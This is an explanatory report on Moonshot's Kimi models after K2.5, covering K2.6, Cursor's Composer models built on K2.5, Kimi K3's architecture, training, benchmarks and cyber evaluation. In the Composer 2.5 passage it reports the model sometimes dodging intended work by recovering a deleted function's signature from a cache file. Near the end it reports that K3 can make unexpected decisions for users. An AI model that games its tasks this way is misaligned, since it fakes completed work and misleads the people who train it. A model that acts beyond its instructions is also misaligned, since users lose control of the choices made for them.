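CAISI's censorship result for K2 Thinking is more likely to apply to K2.5 than its cyber result. K2.5 started from the same K2 pretraining and was trained partly on K2 Thinking's answers, so it could easily have picked up the same censorship. Its cyber skills probably improved, because Moonshot trained it on much more code and more agent tasks. Since the weights are public, an evaluator can test both by giving K2.5 the tasks and questions that CAISI gave K2 Thinking.

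## What later models kept and changed

In the six months after K2.5, Moonshot released three more Kimi models. K2.6 and K2.7 Code kept K2.5's architecture. Kimi K3 has a new architecture and nearly three times as many weights, and Moonshot trained its vision encoder differently. Meanwhile, the American company Cursor trained K2.5 further to make its own coding models.

### K2.6 and K2.7 Code

Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and, on 12 June, K2.7 Code, a coding model built on K2.6. systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)* describes K2.6 as having the same multimodal architecture as K2.5, with stronger coding on long tasks and larger agent swarms. K2.6's vision encoder loads in K2.5's model format, according to Aquiles-ai's *MoonViT-3D*, a repackaged copy of the encoder.

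An unchanged architecture doesn't show how much of a model's training was new. K2.5 kept K2's architecture through 15 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, and a short round of reinforcement learning wouldn't have changed it either. K2.6's reported improvements are in areas that K2.5's reinforcement learning already targeted, so more of that training is the likelier explanation. It is unclear whether either later model also had new pretraining.

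### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, and reports soon appeared that the model was based on K2.5. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's confirmation of 20 March, which described an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

In *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team says it chose K2.5 for the model's speed and its results on internal tests, including how well it predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor continued pretraining the model on a mix of mostly code, mainly in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then briefly in sequences of 256,000. It then fine-tuned the model briefly and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close copy of Cursor's own product.

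Because Moonshot had released only the finished K2.5, Cursor resumed pretraining on a model that had already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | K2.5, tested by Moonshot | K2.5, tested by Cursor | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than K2.5 when both run in Cursor's software, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for K2.5. K2.5 did worse in Cursor's software than in Moonshot's, so part of what Composer 2 learned was probably how to use Cursor's tools. That skill is useful to Cursor's customers, but it isn't a general improvement in coding.

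CursorBench has the same bias, because its tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. The tasks are also closer to ordinary programming than those in most public tests. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its problem description is much shorter. A gain of 25 points is probably too large to come from familiarity with the tools alone. All three benchmarks test coding, so they don't show whether Composer 2 kept K2.5's vision skills.

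Cursor tested whether extra pretraining helps on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better also got higher rewards. The result supports Cursor's decision to pretrain first, but it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's gain came from each phase.

Cursor limits the mismatch between the inference and training engines by recording which experts the inference engine selected for each token and making the training engine use nearly the same ones. Moonshot instead discards tokens for which the mismatch is too large.

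Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, from the same K2.5 checkpoint. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Composer sometimes avoided the intended work, for instance by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so its reliance on K2.5 may be temporary.

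### Kimi K3's architecture

Moonshot put K3 online on 16 July 2026 and released the weights by 27 July. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
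| Layers with full attention | 61 | 24 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 2 |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |

The Kimi Team argues that open models had kept improving their reinforcement learning but stayed near a trillion parameters, which would let the best closed models pull ahead. DeepSeek had different priorities for DeepSeek-V4, which genaiassembling describes in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* as an effort to make million-token contexts efficient. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, less than half as many as K3.

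K3 also has to make long contexts affordable. In 69 of its layers, a method called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the usual comparison of each token with every earlier one. Each attention head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers, which stays the same size however long the text is. For each new token, the head does the following:

1. It multiplies the table's rows by factors between 0 and 1, so old content fades, faster in some rows than in others.
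2. It uses the token's key to look up the value the table currently holds for it.
3. It moves that stored value part of the way towards the token's new value.
4. It reads the table with the token's query to produce an output.

A fixed-size table can't hold every detail of a million tokens, so about every fourth layer still uses full attention. Given the dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, those 24 layers need about 29 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens at 16 bits per number, compared with the roughly 74 gigabytes K2's 61 layers would need.

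A second change, Attention Residuals, affects how layers share results. In K2, every layer adds its output to one running vector, so later results can dilute early ones. K3 groups its layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of nine, and each layer can draw more heavily on the earlier blocks that are useful for the current token.

K3's training also balances the experts differently. It calculates the bias at which each expert would receive its fair share of tokens, 16/896 or about 1.8%, and sets the bias to that value instead of adjusting it by a fixed amount. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the load evens out within a few steps, and engineers no longer have to choose the size of the adjustment.

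### Training choices compared

| | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model starts from | A late K2 checkpoint | Presumably random weights |
| Vision encoder starts from | SigLIP | Random weights |
| Images enter | After about 15 trillion text tokens | In joint training; exact start unclear |
| Vision ratio | "Moderate" | Unclear |
| Context lengths in training | 4K, 32K, 256K | 8K, 64K, 256K, 1M |
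| Position signals | Rotary, extended with YaRN | None |
| Images in supervised fine-tuning | No | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning experts | Grouped by ability | Nine, distilled into one model |

K2's weights wouldn't fit K3's layers, so Moonshot presumably had to train K3's language model from scratch. If that training included images from the first step, K3 uses early fusion in the full sense, unlike K2.5, and follows the schedule that did best in Moonshot's small experiment. Neurohive describes no new experiment on when to introduce images and doesn't give the vision ratio.

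The encoder is the only choice in the table for which Neurohive describes a direct comparison. Moonshot tracked the gradient norm, the overall size of the corrections to the weights, in two versions of the encoder. The norm was higher throughout joint training and often spiked in the older MoonViT-3D, which started from SigLIP, but stayed smooth in the new MoonViT-V2, which started from random weights. The two versions did equally well on vision benchmarks.

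This is good evidence that a large multimodal model doesn't need a contrastively trained encoder. It is weaker evidence that SigLIP's weights caused the spikes, because the encoders also differ in design. MoonViT-V2 has shorter vectors and fewer attention heads, and Hugging Face lists a different normalisation method and no bias terms. Training the old design from random weights would have helped distinguish the effect of the weights from that of the design.

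The benchmark scores were the same, so the result doesn't mean that SigLIP was a bad choice for K2.5. Diogenes / Oratis caution in *Kimi K3* that the finding comes from a very large model with a full multimodal corpus and may not apply to small fine-tuning projects. A team with few images has more to gain from an encoder already trained on images.

K3's encoder, MoonViT-V2, still merges two-by-two patches and pools over time. But it splits attention for video into two steps, first within each frame and then between frames, while K2.5's encoder compares all patches in four frames at once. For four frames of 1,024 patches each, K2.5's method takes about 16.8 million comparisons per attention head. K3's takes about 4.2 million if the second step compares only patches at the same position.

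### A million tokens without YaRN

Unlike K2.5, K3 has no position signals for YaRN to adjust. The fading in its KDA tables distinguishes recent tokens from old ones, and its full-attention layers match tokens by content alone.

Moonshot still had to train K3 on long texts. It increased the sequence length from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens during pretraining, then from 256,000 to a million in a final "cooldown", so most of the training used short sequences, which take less compute. It also rearranged and joined documents to create tasks that require information from across the whole text. Otherwise, the model could have learned to rely mostly on nearby tokens.

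K3's scores on BrowseComp, the web research test, suggest that its long context window works. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch post, reports a score of 90.4 with the full window and no context management, and 91.2 when the software condensed the history after 300,000 tokens. Context management therefore added only 0.8 points, compared with 14.3 for K2.5.

These scores don't isolate the effect of dropping position signals. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also points out that Moonshot reports benchmark scores for the million-token window but no measurements of attention sinks. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in a text, that absorb a large share of the attention regardless of their content.

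### Nine experts and one student

Moonshot built K3's fine-tuning data mainly from long agent tasks, with answers from specialised versions of earlier Kimi models. Neurohive doesn't say whether the examples contain images. Including images would have been easier than for K2.5, because Moonshot's newer models can write answers about them.

For K3's reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept K2.5's grouping of tasks by ability. It trained nine expert models, one for each combination of task group (general tasks, general agent work and coding agents) and reasoning effort (low, high and maximum). An attempt that exceeded its token budget scored −1. Moonshot trained the versions with large budgets first, then gradually reduced the budgets to get versions that use fewer tokens.

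It combined the experts by distillation. A student model writes its own answer, and the expert for that domain and effort level acts as its teacher. The reward for each token is

log (teacher's probability / student's probability),

with a limit on extreme values. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student 20%, the reward is −1.39. A 10,000-token answer therefore provides 10,000 separate signals, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives all its tokens the same score.

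Moonshot never explained how it combined K2.5's experts, so K3's method may be new or only newly disclosed. Moonshot's curves show K3's scores rising with more reinforcement learning. This supports using more computation, but it doesn't show that training nine experts works better than training one model on everything.

### The 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency

Moonshot reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. K3's design and training recipe need about 40% as many operations to reach the same prediction loss on text or other data held out from training. A result that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations with K2's recipe would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ with K3's.

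Even so, K3 needs considerably more arithmetic per token than K2 because it has 3.2 times as many active weights. The comparison is with K2 rather than K2.5, and K2 can't process images, so it presumably provides little evidence about vision.

The gain combines the new architecture with better data and training settings. SemiAnalysis quotes Moonshot's estimate that Attention Residuals raise training efficiency by about 25% with less than 2% overhead. If the gains multiply, the other changes together account for a factor of about two. The contribution of data is the hardest to interpret, because training text that resembles the validation text lowers the loss even if the architecture is no better.

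Moonshot compared K2's type of learning-rate schedule with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training. The team tuned the settings for each schedule separately, since shared settings could favour one of them, and the cosine schedule still gave a lower final loss.

### How K3 compares with K2.5

The K3 scores below come from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Test | K2.5 | K3 | Gain |
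|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college-level image questions) | 78.5 | 81.6 | 3.1 |
| CharXiv (charts) | 77.5 | 84.8 | 7.3 |
| MathVision (mathematics with diagrams) | 84.2 | 94.3 | 10.1 |
| Video-MME (video questions, with subtitles) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 2.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop programs) | 63.3 | 84.8 | 21.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 30.1 | 43.5 | 13.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 56.0 | 5.8 |

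K3 improved most at operating a computer. Its size, data, architecture and later training all changed, so the table can't show what the new encoder or earlier use of images contributed. Moonshot places K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It also warns that K3 can be too proactive, making unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous.

Unlike K2.5's report, K3's includes an evaluation of cyber risks. K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in six software projects and wrote working exploits for 14 of 36 test tasks, compared with 8 for GLM-5.2, another open model. In a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, K3 also beat GLM-5.2 but did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code it chose on the target, in any of 41 tasks.

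### The end of K2.5 on Moonshot's service

Moonshot withdrew K2.5 from its own service on 31 August 2026, seven months after releasing it. Weights that people had already downloaded still work, and the licence lets other companies continue to host and modify them. But researchers can no longer use the service Moonshot recommended for reproducing its published scores, so they have to use another host or run the model themselves.

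K3 was still Moonshot's flagship in late November 2026 and appears to be its newest model as of early December. People who run K2.5 on their own machines can't easily replace it with K3. Based on its published dimensions, K3's weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, compared with 595 gigabytes for K2.5, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve K3. K3's output costs $15 per million tokens on Moonshot's service, five times K2.5's price, and its licence is more restrictive.
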